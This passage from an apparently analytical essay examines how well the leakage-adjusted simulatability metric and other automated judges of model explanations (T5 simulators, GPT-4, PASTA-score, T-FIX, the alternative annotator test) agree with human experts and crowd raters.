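All the figures so far are item-level correlations, which compare labels for individual explanations. Checking how LAS ranks whole methods takes a system-level correlation. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, describe how researchers usually compute it for machine translation. They average the human scores and the automatic scores for each system, then correlate the two lists of averages, so each system counts as one data point. (Gao and colleagues themselves propose a measure based on squared correlations, which estimates how many human labels a metric can save.)

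A metric that is inaccurate on individual explanations can still compare explanation methods well. If T5's errors are random, they cancel out over thousands of explanations, so a simulator with an item-level correlation of 0.29 could still rank every method correctly.

The reverse can happen when the errors favour one method. In the expert sample, explanations improved T5's accuracy by 12.3 percentage points on average and the experts' accuracy by 8.0. The difference of 4.3 points has a margin of error of about 5.5, so it may be due to chance. If T5's overestimate is real and equal for all methods, the ranking stays the same. But if it applied only to ST-RA's explanations, it would exceed their 2.4-point lead over human explanations on SNLI. The item-level correlation could be almost the same in both cases.

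LAS rankings are also somewhat unstable, which limits how well they could match a human ranking. When Hase and colleagues repeated the SNLI comparison with different random seeds, two seeds gave the same order, with human explanations third out of five sources, and another seed put them first. The two orders have a Spearman correlation of 0.7. With RoBERTa as the simulator, human explanations ranked last of the three sources tested.

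Even a full system-level check would have been weak evidence with only five sources. They can be ranked in 120 orders, and chance alone would produce a correlation of 0.9 or higher one time in 24. The experts simulated only two sources, which makes the correlation even less informative. Unless the two tie, it is always 1 or −1, because the experts and T5 rank them either in the same order or in the opposite one.

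## Where do the proxy labels and the experts disagree?

T5 and the experts gave different leakage labels to 132 of the 600 explanations. Hase and colleagues report that most of these disagreements were false negatives, which the expert labelled leaking and T5 labelled non-leaking. There were 87 false negatives and 45 false positives, which T5 labelled leaking and the expert labelled non-leaking.

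The error counts are correct, but they don't show which kind of explanation T5 is more likely to get wrong. Finding that out requires dividing the errors by the size of a group, and the answer depends on which group is used.

| Explanations | Number | T5 and the expert disagreed on |
|---|---|---|
| T5 labelled non-leaking | 214 | 87 (41%) |
| T5 labelled leaking | 386 | 45 (12%) |
| Expert found leaking | 428 | 87 (20%) |
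| Expert found non-leaking | 172 | 45 (26%) |

T5 is wrong far more often when it labels an explanation non-leaking than when it labels one leaking. It missed 20% of the explanations that leaked for the expert and wrongly flagged 26% of those that didn't, but the difference has a margin of error of about 8 points, so the two rates could be equal. False negatives outnumber false positives mainly because the experts found many more leaking explanations than non-leaking ones, so T5 had more chances to miss one.

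Many of the 87 false negatives may also be lucky guesses by the experts. On the 214 explanations that T5 labelled non-leaking, the experts were right 41% of the time, not much more than the 33% expected by chance. If they guessed whenever an explanation was uninformative, and no explanation misled them, only about 24 of the 87 were real leaks that T5 missed. Some explanations surely did mislead them, so the number of real leaks is probably higher.

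Hase and colleagues print eight items with both sets of labels, and the only leakage disagreement among them is a false positive. The question is where there is likely to be more than just a kosher restaurant, and the choices are New York City, Jewish neighborhoods and Jerusalem. The correct answer is New York City, but the human explanation is "kosher restaurant is not in new york city." T5 picked New York City from the explanation alone, presumably because the name appears in it. The expert picked one of the other answers, as most people would if they took the sentence literally.

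### Leakage errors in the full datasets

Because Hase and colleagues balanced the sample, T5 labelled 36% of the sampled explanations non-leaking, compared with about 15% of all human explanations on CommonsenseQA and 3% on SNLI. This distorts the 20% and 26% in the table, because each figure combines the explanations T5 labelled leaking and non-leaking in the wrong proportions.

Medical researchers call this problem verification bias. Cronin and Vickers (2008) illustrate it with an imaginary cancer scan in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*. Of 500 patients, 100 have abnormal scans. Doctors biopsy 75 of these and find cancer in 50. They also biopsy 40 of the 400 patients with normal scans and find cancer in 5. Among the patients who had biopsies, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. But if cancer is as common in the patients who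 weren't biopsied, about 67 of the 100 patients with abnormal scans and 50 of the 400 with normal scans have it, so the scan catches only 57% of cancers.

The standard correction takes the error rate for each test result and applies it to everyone who got that result. For human explanations on CommonsenseQA, this gives:

False negatives = 0.15 × 0.41 ≈ 6.1% of all items

False positives = 0.85 × 0.12 ≈ 9.9% of all items

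(The results come from the unrounded error rates.) The same calculation for SNLI uses 0.03 and 0.97.

| | Expert sample | CommonsenseQA (human explanations) | SNLI (human explanations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking according to T5 | 64% | 85% | 97% |
| Leaking according to the expert | 71% | 81% | 87% |
| False negatives, out of all items | 14.5% | 6.1% | 1.2% |
| False positives, out of all items | 7.5% | 9.9% | 11.3% |
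| Expert's leaking explanations that T5 misses | 20% | 8% | 1% |
| Expert's non-leaking explanations that T5 flags | 26% | 53% | 86% |

Most errors in the full datasets would therefore be false positives. On SNLI, they would outnumber false negatives by about nine to one, and T5 would give the label "leaking" to most explanations that an expert would find non-leaking.

These estimates assume that the error rates from the pooled sample hold for human explanations in each dataset, which the published tables can't confirm.

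The correction also assumes that only the test result affected which items the researchers checked, which isn't quite true here. Hase and colleagues also balanced the sample on whether T5 guessed correctly from the input and explanation together, so it contains too many items on which T5 failed even with both. If those items were unusually hard for the experts too, the 12% error rate is too high. On SNLI, the true rate would have to be below 1.3% for false negatives to outnumber false positives, which seems unlikely. On CommonsenseQA, it would only have to be below 7.2%, so that result is less secure.

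Cronin and Vickers warn that the correction becomes unstable when the test misses very few cases. In their example, finding one cancer instead of two among the 40 patients with normal scans raises the corrected success rate from 77% to 87%. The pooled figures here are fairly stable because they include 87 false negatives and 45 false positives. Separate corrections for the four combinations of dataset and source would be less stable, since each would have on average only 22 and 11.

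### Do 85% and 97% of human explanations really leak?

These calculations use T5's own estimates of how often explanations leak. For SNLI, there is independent support from *e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018), which introduced the human explanations for this dataset. A different kind of network, trained in that paper to predict the label from the explanation alone, was right on 96.83% of the test items.

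But T5 had also been trained on many of these explanations. *REV* (Chen, Brahman and colleagues, 2022) notes that most of them follow a template that depends on the label, such as "A implies B". A trained model can learn which phrases go with which label, including phrases that wouldn't be enough for a person to determine the label. This could be why T5 finds more leaks than the experts did.

The best comparison for CommonsenseQA comes from *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales* (Sun, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2022). Annotators saw the explanation and the answer choices without the question, and could answer "cannot tell" instead of guessing. On 100 questions, their majority choice was correct 43% of the time. One of the researchers also read 1,221 explanations and judged that about 52% gave away the answer.

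Both figures are far below 85%, though Sun and colleagues used a later version of the dataset, which has worse explanations and five answer choices instead of three. About a fifth of the explanations in that version are stock phrases unrelated to the question. Even if none of those leak, leaving them out would raise the 52% only to about 64%. Other differences between the versions could explain the rest of the gap, but lucky guesses probably account for some of it, since T5 always had to choose an answer.

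### How the errors affect LAS

Although false negatives would be rare in the full datasets, they affect LAS more than false positives do. Half of the score is LAS₀, the average gain among explanations that T5 labels non-leaking. If 41% of these leak for an expert, then:

LAS₀ = 0.59 × (average gain on explanations that don't leak for the expert) + 0.41 × (average gain on those that do)

The false negatives therefore determine about 20% of the score, while the false positives, which are averaged into the larger group, determine about 6%. On SNLI, about 120 false negatives would affect the score more than three times as much as 1,100 false positives. Hase and colleagues were right to draw attention to false negatives, even if they aren't T5's most common error.

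How much this changes LAS depends on the two average gains in the formula. If they differed by 10 points, the false negatives would shift LAS by 2 points, almost as much as the 2.4-point difference between ST-RA and human explanations on SNLI. The paper doesn't break down the gains by both T5's and the experts' leakage labels, so even the direction of the shift is unknown.

False positives also remove explanations from LAS₀. By the estimates above, an expert would judge about 1,290 of the 9,824 human explanations on SNLI to be non-leaking, but T5 would put only about 175 of those in its non-leaking group. If experts sorted the explanations, LAS₀ would be an average over a largely different set.

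*RORA* (Jiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) tested LAS on StrategyQA, a dataset of true-or-false questions, using explanations that stated the answer outright. The simulator classified every explanation as leaking, which left no non-leaking explanations to average over (n₀ = 0), so LAS was undefined.

Better leakage labels wouldn't solve every problem with leaking explanations. Jiang and colleagues also tested LAS on ECQA, a set of more detailed human explanations for CommonsenseQA. Explanations that only restated the answer scored 0.506, while the human ones scored 0.365. A restated answer greatly helps any simulator that would otherwise have guessed wrong, and LAS counts this as a gain even within the leaking group. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020) had already questioned how averaging the leaking and non-leaking groups could solve the leakage problem when trivial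 explanations give away the label.

### Gains and losses that the experts didn't share

Where T5's example-level LAS was 1 or −1, the experts' was usually 0.

| T5's score | Experts: −1 | Experts: 0 | Experts: 1 | Experts' average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 27% | 66% | 7% | −0.20 |
| 0 | 8% | 78% | 14% | 0.06 |
| 1 | 3% | 65% | 31% | 0.28 |

According to Hase and colleagues, when T5's score is −1 and the experts' is 0, the explanation worsened T5's prediction but not the experts'. When T5's score is 1 and the experts' is 0, they say the experts could already predict the output from the input, so the explanation didn't help them.

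An SNLI item shows the first pattern. Its two sentences are "Taking a break to watch some TV" and "Taking a neverending break", and the human explanation is "Some TV is not enough to be on a neverending break." T5 predicted the label correctly from the sentences alone but got it wrong when also given the explanation, perhaps because of the odd wording. The explanation made no difference for the experts.

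The question about John's hose is an example of the second. John found his old hose near his car, and ST-RA answered "garage" rather than "garden shed" or "hardware store". T5 predicted this answer only when given the explanation ("garage is the only place where you can find old water hoses"), but a person can infer it from the car. The experts' score was 0, most likely because the expert who saw only the question also chose "garage".

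A score of 0 is ambiguous, though, because the simulator may have been right both times or wrong both times. Chen and colleagues applied LAS to 250 explanations that GPT-3, an early large language model, had written for CommonsenseQA answers. They were good by the standards of the time, but 56% of them scored 0. Chen and colleagues point out that such a score doesn't show whether the explanation supports the answer, since the simulator may have predicted the answer from the question alone.

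The shift towards 0 is also less striking than it looks, because the experts scored 73% of all items 0, so 65% or 66% is slightly below average. The same shift happens in the other direction, with T5 scoring 0 on 49 of the 105 items where the experts recorded a gain and on 29 of the 57 where they recorded a loss. Any two noisy measurements behave like this when most values are 0. T5 does differ from the experts in recording more changes overall, on 244 items compared with their 162.

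Hase and colleagues conclude that a human LAS would be slightly closer to 0 than T5's. That seems likely for scores well above or below 0, but not for every score. Where T5 showed no change, the experts still gained about 6 percentage points on average, with a margin of error of about 5. A set of explanations that doesn't help T5 could therefore still help people somewhat.

Bad explanations can mislead people too. The experts shared 23 of T5's 85 losses. One was an SNLI item about a man sorting food in a room full of donations, for which ST-RA's explanation was "Food donations are not stored."

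### A weak simulator

The simplest cause of these disagreements is that T5-Base has less background knowledge than a person. It didn't connect a car with a garage without help, and an awkward explanation could change its answer from right to wrong. It may also miss a leak when the explanation paraphrases the answer, much as ROUGE, a word-overlap metric, can give a correct answer a lower score for using different words.

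The simulator's training may have added to the problem on CommonsenseQA, where T5 wasn't trained to predict from the explanation alone. This would likely make its leakage labels less accurate, although Hase and colleagues don't make this connection. The evidence suggests that any effect was small. Hase and colleagues saw similar trends on both datasets, and when Wiegreffe and colleagues gave a model only the human explanations, it was right 84.84% of the time, almost exactly T5's estimate of the leakage rate.

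If T5's weakness is the main cause, a stronger simulator should gain less from explanations. Hase and colleagues tried RoBERTa-Large as the simulator on SNLI, with three of their five sources of explanations. One source was ST-RE, the reasoning counterpart of ST-RA. ST-RE writes a single explanation before choosing an answer.

| Source of explanations | LAS with T5-Base | LAS with RoBERTa-Large |
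|---|---|---|
| Human | 4.31 (± 1.97) | −1.09 (± 2.69) |
| ST-RE | 0.55 (± 0.87) | −0.44 (± 0.95) |
| ST-RA | 6.74 (± 4.53) | 4.74 (± 9.68) |

All three scores fell and ended up closer to 0, as one would expect if RoBERTa needed less help. But only the human explanations allow a clean comparison, because for the other two sources Hase and colleagues changed the task model along with the simulator. The 5.4-point drop for human explanations is too large to attribute to sampling error, and it is larger than the 3.7-point range across the three random seeds they tried with T5. The RoBERTa score for ST-RA is so uncertain that one can conclude almost nothing from it.

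Hase and colleagues suggest that the two simulators may differ because of their pretraining, their architecture or how efficiently they learn from examples. The researchers didn't check RoBERTa's labels against the experts'. A more capable simulator can bring new problems. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) found in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* that current language models often solve the task themselves and make little use of the explanation.

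### Pragmatic drift

Besides being weaker than the experts, T5 was trained on thousands of ST-RA's answers and explanations, so it may interpret ST-RA's phrasing in ways that a person wouldn't. Hase and colleagues call this pragmatic drift, a term they take from *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman, 2020).

Lazaridou and colleagues trained a "speaker" model to describe one of two pictures so that a "listener" model could identify it. Pragmatic drift occurs when a person interprets the description differently from how the speaker model uses it. The researchers measured this drift as the listener model's success rate minus that of human listeners. When the two models invented their own code, the listener model chose the right picture 98% of the time on the harder pairs, while people did no better than chance.

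Drift can happen even when the captions are correct English. In one version of the experiment, the speaker model could only choose among captions that people had written for the picture. It chose "Mike has a hat", which was true of both pictures, so a person could only guess. The listener model still picked the right picture, because the two models had trained together and come to use the caption for something more specific, such as the colour of the hat. Drift got worse as the models became freer to adapt to each other. When only the speaker's choice of captions could change, people did 4 points better than the listener model, but when both models could also change how they processed the pictures, people did 8 points worse.

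In the LAS study, T5 learned from ST-RA's explanations, but ST-RA never adjusted to T5. Hase and colleagues compared how accurately T5 and the experts predicted outputs when given both the input and the explanation. The experts were better at predicting people's labels, and T5 was better at predicting ST-RA's answers. The difference in accuracy averaged 12.83 percentage points across datasets and simulators.

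That figure describes the expert sample, which deliberately includes many of T5's failures. On the full SNLI test set, T5 predicts 98.36% of the human labels when it has the explanations, so a person could beat it by at most 1.64 points. The experts' advantage in predicting human labels therefore comes at least partly from how Hase and colleagues chose the sample. The sampling is less likely to explain T5's advantage in predicting ST-RA, because oversampling T5's failures would have made that advantage look smaller.

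Drift could be a greater problem when developers use a simulator to train the task model. Hase and colleagues also tried this, rewarding explanations that helped the simulator and penalising those that leaked the answer to it. The leakage rate for the multi-task rationalizing model on CommonsenseQA fell from 85.58% to 75.21%, but they caution that this kind of training may increase pragmatic drift. A task model could lower its measured leakage by using phrasings that give the answer away to a person but not to the simulator, and each of those would be a new false negative. The experts didn't simulate the retrained models, so nobody knows how much of the improvement a human reader would notice.

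## Which human judgement should a metric be checked against?

Hase, Zhang and Xie checked T5 by doing its task of predicting outputs themselves. They also collected another kind of human judgement, ratings of how good the explanations were, and these had almost no connection to LAS.

### Crowd ratings of the same explanations

The team took 200 items from each dataset and presented each with five unlabelled explanations in shuffled order, one from a person and one from each of the four task models. Workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, rated each explanation from 1 to 5 according to whether it told them why "they" had picked the answer. The CommonsenseQA instructions attributed all the answers to other people. Workers were supposed to judge how well the explanation supported the answer, even if it was untrue, and to give low ratings to explanations that contradicted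 or merely repeated the answer.

Three workers responded to each item, giving 600 responses per dataset. To filter out careless workers, the team picked explanations that plainly contradicted the answers they were meant to explain, and dropped anyone who had rated these above 2 on CommonsenseQA or above 3 on SNLI. This left 466 responses for CommonsenseQA and 436 for SNLI, 902 in total. Each response covered all five explanations of an item, so there were about 4,500 individual ratings.

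These are the average ratings, grouped by T5's leakage label and example-level LAS, with 95% margins of error:

| | LAS −1 | LAS 0 | LAS 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA, leaking | 2.39 (± 0.36) | 2.65 (± 0.08) | 2.58 (± 0.15) |
| CommonsenseQA, non-leaking | 2.31 (± 0.21) | 2.40 (± 0.10) | 2.28 (± 0.34) |
| SNLI, leaking | 2.96 (± 0.45) | 3.25 (± 0.06) | 3.18 (± 0.15) |
| SNLI, non-leaking | 2.78 (± 0.31) | 2.94 (± 0.12) | 2.61 (± 0.46) |

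The ratings don't rise from left to right in any row, as they would if people preferred the explanations that helped T5. The highest average is always in the middle column, although most of the differences are within the margins of error.

A second breakdown, by whether T5 predicted the output correctly, helps to explain this.

| T5's prediction from | CommonsenseQA: wrong | CommonsenseQA: right | SNLI: wrong | SNLI: right |
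|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input and explanation | 2.34 | 2.60 | 2.85 | 3.22 |
| Input alone | 2.38 | 2.63 | 2.90 | 3.24 |
| Explanation alone | 2.44 | 2.58 | 3.02 | 3.21 |

Example-level LAS is T5's success in the first row minus its success in the second. Ratings go up by nearly the same amount in both rows, so the subtraction removes most of the connection with ratings. An explanation can only score 1 if T5 guessed wrong from the input alone, and workers gave lower ratings on those items. A likely reason is that answers that are hard to guess from the question are often wrong or strange, and people are less impressed by arguments for answers they disagree with, regardless of the instructions.

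Hase and colleagues conclude that leakage predicts the ratings best. In their regression, T5's success from the explanation alone has a coefficient of 0.21 on CommonsenseQA and 0.27 on SNLI (p < 0.001 for both), compared with 0.14 and 0.20 for its success with input and explanation together. The plain averages don't show this ranking, because the gap in average rating between T5's right and wrong answers is smallest when it sees the explanation alone. The paper doesn't describe the regression in enough detail to explain the difference. The regression also treats all ratings as independent, although each worker rated five explanations of the same item side by side, so the p-values are probably too small. People plausibly give higher ratings to explanations that make the answer obvious, but it is less certain that leakage matters more than anything else.

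The paper presents the crowd study as one of two experiments validating T5 as a stand-in for people, but only the expert simulation can do that. The crowd ratings don't match LAS, but they measure plausibility, which LAS was designed not to measure, so neither a match nor a mismatch is evidence for or against LAS.

Another possible explanation is that T5 was a poor simulator. The explanations that help *people* predict a model may also be the ones that people rate highly.

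### Convincing explanations that mislead

In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023, a different team from the Chen and colleagues who wrote *REV*) tested this with human simulators. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answered yes/no questions from StrategyQA and explained their answers. The researchers then had language models write related questions, known as counterfactuals. People read the original explanation and inferred how the model would answer each new question, or marked the answer as impossible to infer. An explanation's *precision* is the share of their inferences that matched the model's real answers. Giving away the original answer doesn't raise precision, because people predict the answers to other questions.

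In one example, GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a BLT in Casablanca because Morocco is a Muslim-majority country, pork is not commonly eaten there, and a BLT contains bacon. A reader would expect GPT-4 to answer that pork belly is hard to find there too, but it answered that it isn't. The explanation is sensible and factually sound, but it misleads the reader about what the model will do.

An explanation can also be rated poorly even though it accurately describes the model's behaviour. One of the sample answers in the researchers' prompts is that an Asian black bear can use chopsticks because omnivores can use chopsticks. Nobody would rate that explanation highly, but if the model goes on to answer that pigs, which are also omnivores, can use chopsticks, its behaviour matches the explanation.

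To compare the two standards, Chen and colleagues collected four explanations for each question from two models, each of which wrote one explanation before answering and one after. They computed each explanation's precision and had people rate its plausibility, meaning whether it justified the correct answer ("yes", "moderate" or "no"). They then correlated precision with plausibility across the four explanations for each question and averaged the results over questions. The average Spearman correlation was 0.021. The plausibility raters' correlation with one another was 0.376.

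A correlation of 0.376 between raters is low, so noise must explain some of the gap, but it probably explains only part. The attenuation formula gives the effect of random errors on a correlation. If we take 0.376 as the reliability of the plausibility ratings, noise in those ratings would multiply the true correlation by √0.376, or about 0.61, turning a true correlation of 0.3 into 0.18. For it to shrink to 0.021, the precision scores would need a reliability of about 0.013, which would make them almost pure noise.

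The precision scores are certainly noisy. Chen and colleagues generated ten counterfactuals per explanation, but people could draw an inference for only about 59% of them, so each explanation's score rests on about six yes-or-no outcomes. That gives it a standard error of about 16 percentage points, while the average precision of the four kinds of explanation only ranged from 76.8% to 83.9%. Still, the scores do respond to large differences in quality. When the researchers forced a model to explain an answer it had not chosen, precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%. The noise could obscure a true correlation of 0.1, but a strong correlation is very unlikely.

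A more serious complication is that raters judged whether an explanation justified the *correct* answer, but the models were right only about 76% of the time on StrategyQA. An accurate account of how a model reached a wrong answer would therefore get a poor rating. Asking whether the explanation supported the model's own answer, as the LAS crowd study did, might have produced a higher correlation, but it would not have helped with the Casablanca explanation, which does support its answer.

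Both studies, one using a small trained simulator and the other using people, found that ratings of an explanation are a poor guide to whether it makes a model predictable. A metric of simulatability therefore needs to be checked against people who try to predict the model's outputs. For Chen and colleagues, this also means that training a model on human approval may make its explanations more convincing without making them more informative about the model.

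### A metric trained on ratings

For researchers who want to measure plausibility, human ratings are the right reference. In *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations*, Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues trained a metric, the PASTA-score, to reproduce people's ratings of explanations of image classifiers. The explanations were either heat maps showing which parts of an image mattered or lists of concepts the classifier had detected.

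The training data cover 1,000 images from four datasets and 20 explanation methods. After instruction developed with a psychologist's help, 24 participants answered six questions about the explanations, including whether an explanation was easy to understand and whether it matched how they would have explained the classification themselves. Each explanation received five ratings per question, for a total of 633,000 ratings. To predict these ratings, the PASTA-score uses a pretrained vision-language model to convert an explanation into a list of numbers and a small network to turn those numbers into a rating. Kazmierczak and colleagues ensured that no image or explanation method appeared in both the training and the test data, so the network couldn't score well by memorizing which methods people liked.

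Although the dataset is large, the score reflects the tastes of only 24 people, who each supplied more than 26,000 ratings on average. It also discards their disagreements, because the network learns only the most common of the five ratings for each item. On a five-point scale, that rating may come from just two people.

In their applications, Kazmierczak and colleagues use the version of the score trained on whether an explanation matches the rater's own, which is purely a measure of plausibility. If a classifier recognised dogs by the grass behind them, a heat map that revealed this would score badly, because people look at the animal itself. The researchers recommend combining their score with a separate measure of faithfulness for this kind of reason.

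### Who counts as an expert?

"Expert" has meant different things in these studies. In the LAS study, the experts were the authors, who knew the task and the models. Chen and colleagues recruited Mechanical Turk workers who had answered at least 9 of 11 questions correctly in a qualification exam. The researchers also answered the workers' questions over Slack throughout. These workers, who served as simulators, needed skill more than specialist knowledge, because they had to follow the model's reasoning even when it was wrong and fill gaps in it with ordinary facts, which they could look up.

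That seems the right kind of expertise for simulation on everyday questions. On specialised tasks, a layperson may not be able to tell what an explanation implies. For example, a doctor will predict more from "the patient is hypotensive" than most people would.

*T-FIX* (Havaldar, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses specialists differently, to define what a good explanation contains. The benchmark has 100 examples in each of seven areas: two in cosmology, two in psychology and three in medicine. For each area, an OpenAI model searched the literature and drafted a list of criteria that matter for the prediction. One specialist, such as a gastrointestinal surgeon or an astrophysics professor, then corrected the list. One criterion for predicting sepsis is that the patient is over 65.

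To score an explanation, GPT-4o splits it into single claims, removes those that are unsupported or irrelevant, and compares the rest with the criteria. A claim that fully matches a criterion gets 1, a partial match gets 0.5, and everything else, including the removed claims, gets 0. The explanation's score is the average. For example, "The patient is at risk as they are 72 years old" would get 1 on the age criterion.

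Havaldar and colleagues call this property expert alignment and treat it as separate from plausibility and faithfulness. It is clearly separate from faithfulness, since a model's explanation could include a patient's age because medical texts do, even though the prediction depended on something else. T-FIX scores would therefore be no better than crowd ratings as a check on LAS.

The specialists wrote the criteria but did little of the checking. Six doctoral students in machine learning, two per example, reviewed how GPT-4o matched claims to criteria in 35 explanations. They judged the matching 92% accurate, but the kappa between annotators was only 0.41. In interviews, each specialist also reviewed 10 to 20 claims and largely agreed with the scores, though somewhat less in medicine. A machine learning student can check whether a claim about a patient's age fits a written criterion about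 age, but may not know whether a surgeon would accept a description of safe tissue. The evidence on that comes from one surgeon, who reviewed at most 20 claims. Havaldar and colleagues acknowledge that it would have been better to have more specialists write the criteria and check the scores.

### When people disagree

Adding more or better experts won't always produce a single answer. Hase and colleagues conclude from Pavlick and Kwiatkowski's relabelling study that items like those in SNLI can have a distribution of labels instead of a consensus.

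Disagreement among readers limits how well any metric can match them. Suppose that 60% of readers would label a sentence pair "neutral" and 40% would decide that the second sentence follows from the first. Two readers chosen at random agree on this item 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). A program that always answers "neutral" agrees with a random reader 60% of the time, and no program can do better. A program can therefore agree with readers more often than they agree with each other just by always giving the majority's answer, without understanding the item any better than they do.

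Disagreement between annotators can also be informative. Chen and colleagues give the example of a model's explanation that a monkey would not outlive a human because monkeys live about 20 years and humans about 80. Annotators disagreed about whether they could infer from this how the model would answer "Can turtles outlive sharks?" Some thought they could, because the explanation shows that the model compares lifespans, while others thought they couldn't, because it doesn't mention turtles or sharks. The researchers therefore told annotators to infer an answer only if the explanation, together with common knowledge, logically implied one. Agreement was still only moderate on StrategyQA, and lower on a second dataset where the model chose the better of two replies to a post.

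Some of that disagreement comes from the explanation itself. If careful readers draw different conclusions about a model from the same sentence, the sentence is ambiguous, and a measure of simulatability should reflect that. The LAS expert study couldn't measure this ambiguity because it had only one person per role. With ten readers per role, the gain could be the share who predict the model's output with the explanation minus the share who predict it from the input alone. If nine out of ten predicted it with the explanation and four out of ten without, the gain would be 0.5.

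When several people label an item, the method of combining their labels into one reference can greatly change the result. The review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* describes a study of automatic summaries of medical text in which a judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time, but with the majority of the experts only 51% of the time. Across the 13 studies whose agreement rates the review compares, the median was 83% and the lowest was 66%, so the judge is typical by the first measure and worse than all the others by the second.

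Matching at least one expert is an easy standard, and it gets easier with every expert added. If matches were independent, a judge that matched each of three experts only 45% of the time would match at least one of them 83% of the time (1 − 0.55³).

The choice would matter just as much for leakage. Suppose three people each guess the output from three possible answers, using an explanation that tells them nothing. At least one of them will be right 70% of the time, a majority 26% of the time, and all three 4% of the time. The single reader in the LAS study would be right 33% of the time. A majority vote would remove only a few of these lucky guesses. Requiring all three to be right would remove nearly all of them, but it would miss any leak that one reader overlooked.

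### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, avoid choosing a single reference. Their procedure is the alt-test, on which *BenGER* relies. It needs at least three people who have labelled the same items, usually between 50 and 100 of them. The steps are:

1. Leave out one annotator, j. For every item, measure how close the model's label is to the labels of the remaining annotators, and how close j's label is to them. For categories, closeness is the share of the others who gave the same label. For numerical scores, it depends on the distance from the others' scores.
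2. Count the items on which the model was at least as close as j, and the items on which j was at least as close as the model. Ties count for both. Dividing by the number of items gives two shares, ρ(model) and ρ(j).
3. Test whether ρ(model) is significantly greater than ρ(j) − ε, where ε is a margin in the model's favour. The test is a t-test on the item-by-item differences.
4. Repeat this for every annotator and correct the p-values for the number of tests. The model's winning rate is the share of annotators it beats, and it passes if this is at least 0.5.

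The margin ε represents the money and effort that using the model saves. Calderon and colleagues set it to 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts, because replacing an expert saves more. This makes the test more lenient where the human labels are most valuable. With a margin of 0.2, a model can pass even if it does somewhat worse than the expert it replaces, as long as the shortfall is clearly less than 20 percentage points.

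*LEXam* (Fan, Ni and colleagues, 2025) applied the test with no margin (ε = 0). Its benchmark is made from 340 law exams at the University of Zurich. Three language models grade each long answer, and the lowest grade counts. To check this combined judge, three experts with Swiss master's degrees in law independently graded the same 50 answers from 0 to 10. Their grades correlated at 0.70 and differed by 1.95 points on average.

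For each expert, Fan and colleagues took the mean grade of the other two and counted who came closer to it.

| Expert left out | Judge closer | Expert closer | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 36 | 14 | 0.002 |
| Expert 2 | 34 | 16 | 0.009 |
| Expert 3 | 37 | 13 | 0.001 |

For Expert 1, ρ(j) − ρ(model) is 14/50 − 36/50, or −0.44. The standard error is about 0.13, so the difference is 3.4 standard errors below zero. The judge also beat the other two experts, which gives it a winning rate of 1.

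This doesn't mean that the judge grades law exams better than lawyers do. Each expert's grade contains personal quirks, so a grader without them can more easily come closer to the average of two colleagues. If the experts' grades vary independently around a true grade, following the same bell curve, a judge that always gave the true grade would win about 70% of these comparisons. The LEXam judge won 71%, so it could hardly have done better. But it would have done equally well by matching a consensus that was wrong, since the test has no other standard. Calderon and colleagues prove that, by their measure, the best possible judge reproduces the annotators' majority label or average score. If two lawyers give an answer 2 and 8 because they disagree about the law, the ideal grade by that measure is 5, even though neither lawyer would defend it.

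The result is probably also a little inflated. Fan and colleagues tried several models and combinations on the experts' grades before adopting this one, and the option that scores best in such a comparison usually does so partly by chance. Testing it on a new set of graded answers would show how much of the result was due to chance.

High disagreement among annotators makes the test harder to pass, because it becomes difficult to tell who is closer to the others. Calderon and colleagues consider this useful, since it can expose unclear instructions or unsuitable annotators. They also found that a model may pass on one part of a task and fail on another. When rating photographs of skin lesions, all the models they tried passed on colour but had trouble with asymmetry and irregular borders.

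The alt-test can't show which judgement to ask people for. A model that passed against the Mechanical Turk workers would be a good substitute for people rating explanations, but Chen and colleagues' results suggest that it could still be a poor guide to whether those explanations make a model predictable. Applying the test to LAS would require new data from three experts in each of the three roles, or nine people per item. Fifty items would need 450 responses, a quarter of the 1,800 that Hase, Zhang and Xie gave. The test would show, for each role separately, whether T5 can replace a person, and T5 might well pass in one role and fail in another.

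## Do large language models stand in for human simulators better?

Many of T5's errors look like those of a reader who knows too little. Large language models have much more background knowledge. A researcher can also describe the job to them in a prompt instead of training them on thousands of the task model's answers, so they have less chance to learn meanings for the task model's phrases that a human reader wouldn't see. Both differences should make them more like human readers.

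### GPT-4 and trained annotators

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* was an early test of this. Chen and colleagues treated simulation as logical entailment, so people predicted a model's answer to a new question only if that answer followed from the model's explanation.

Three annotators who had passed the qualification exam judged each new question. Chen and colleagues then gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the same task and used Cohen's kappa to measure agreement on StrategyQA and SHP, a dataset of paired replies to posts.

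| Kappa between | StrategyQA | SHP |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 0.504 | 0.265 |
| A person and GPT-3.5 | 0.339 | 0.058 |
| A person and GPT-4 | 0.486 | 0.296 |

GPT-4 agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. Chen and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's labels on SHP were less noisy than human ones, and they used it instead of people for their SHP results. They kept human simulators for StrategyQA.

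Matching a kappa of 0.265 is weak evidence, though, because a kappa that low means trained people often disagreed about what an explanation implied. The attenuation formula gives a rough estimate of how well a better simulator could do. If we treat kappa as a correlation and take 0.265 as the reliability of one person's labels, a simulator that always gave the noise-free human answer would agree with a single annotator at √0.265, or about 0.51. The corresponding figure for StrategyQA is 0.71. GPT-4's agreement was well below both figures, so it resembled another noisy annotator rather than an ideal one.

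A language model's errors may also all be in the same direction, whereas people's errors may mostly cancel out over many explanations.

This is a specific concern on SHP because GPT-4 was both a simulator and one of the task models. When an explanation leaves a gap, GPT-4 fills it with the same knowledge it uses to answer the question, while a person fills it with human knowledge. This could make GPT-4 better than a person at predicting its own answers, and its explanations would then look more precise than they are for people.

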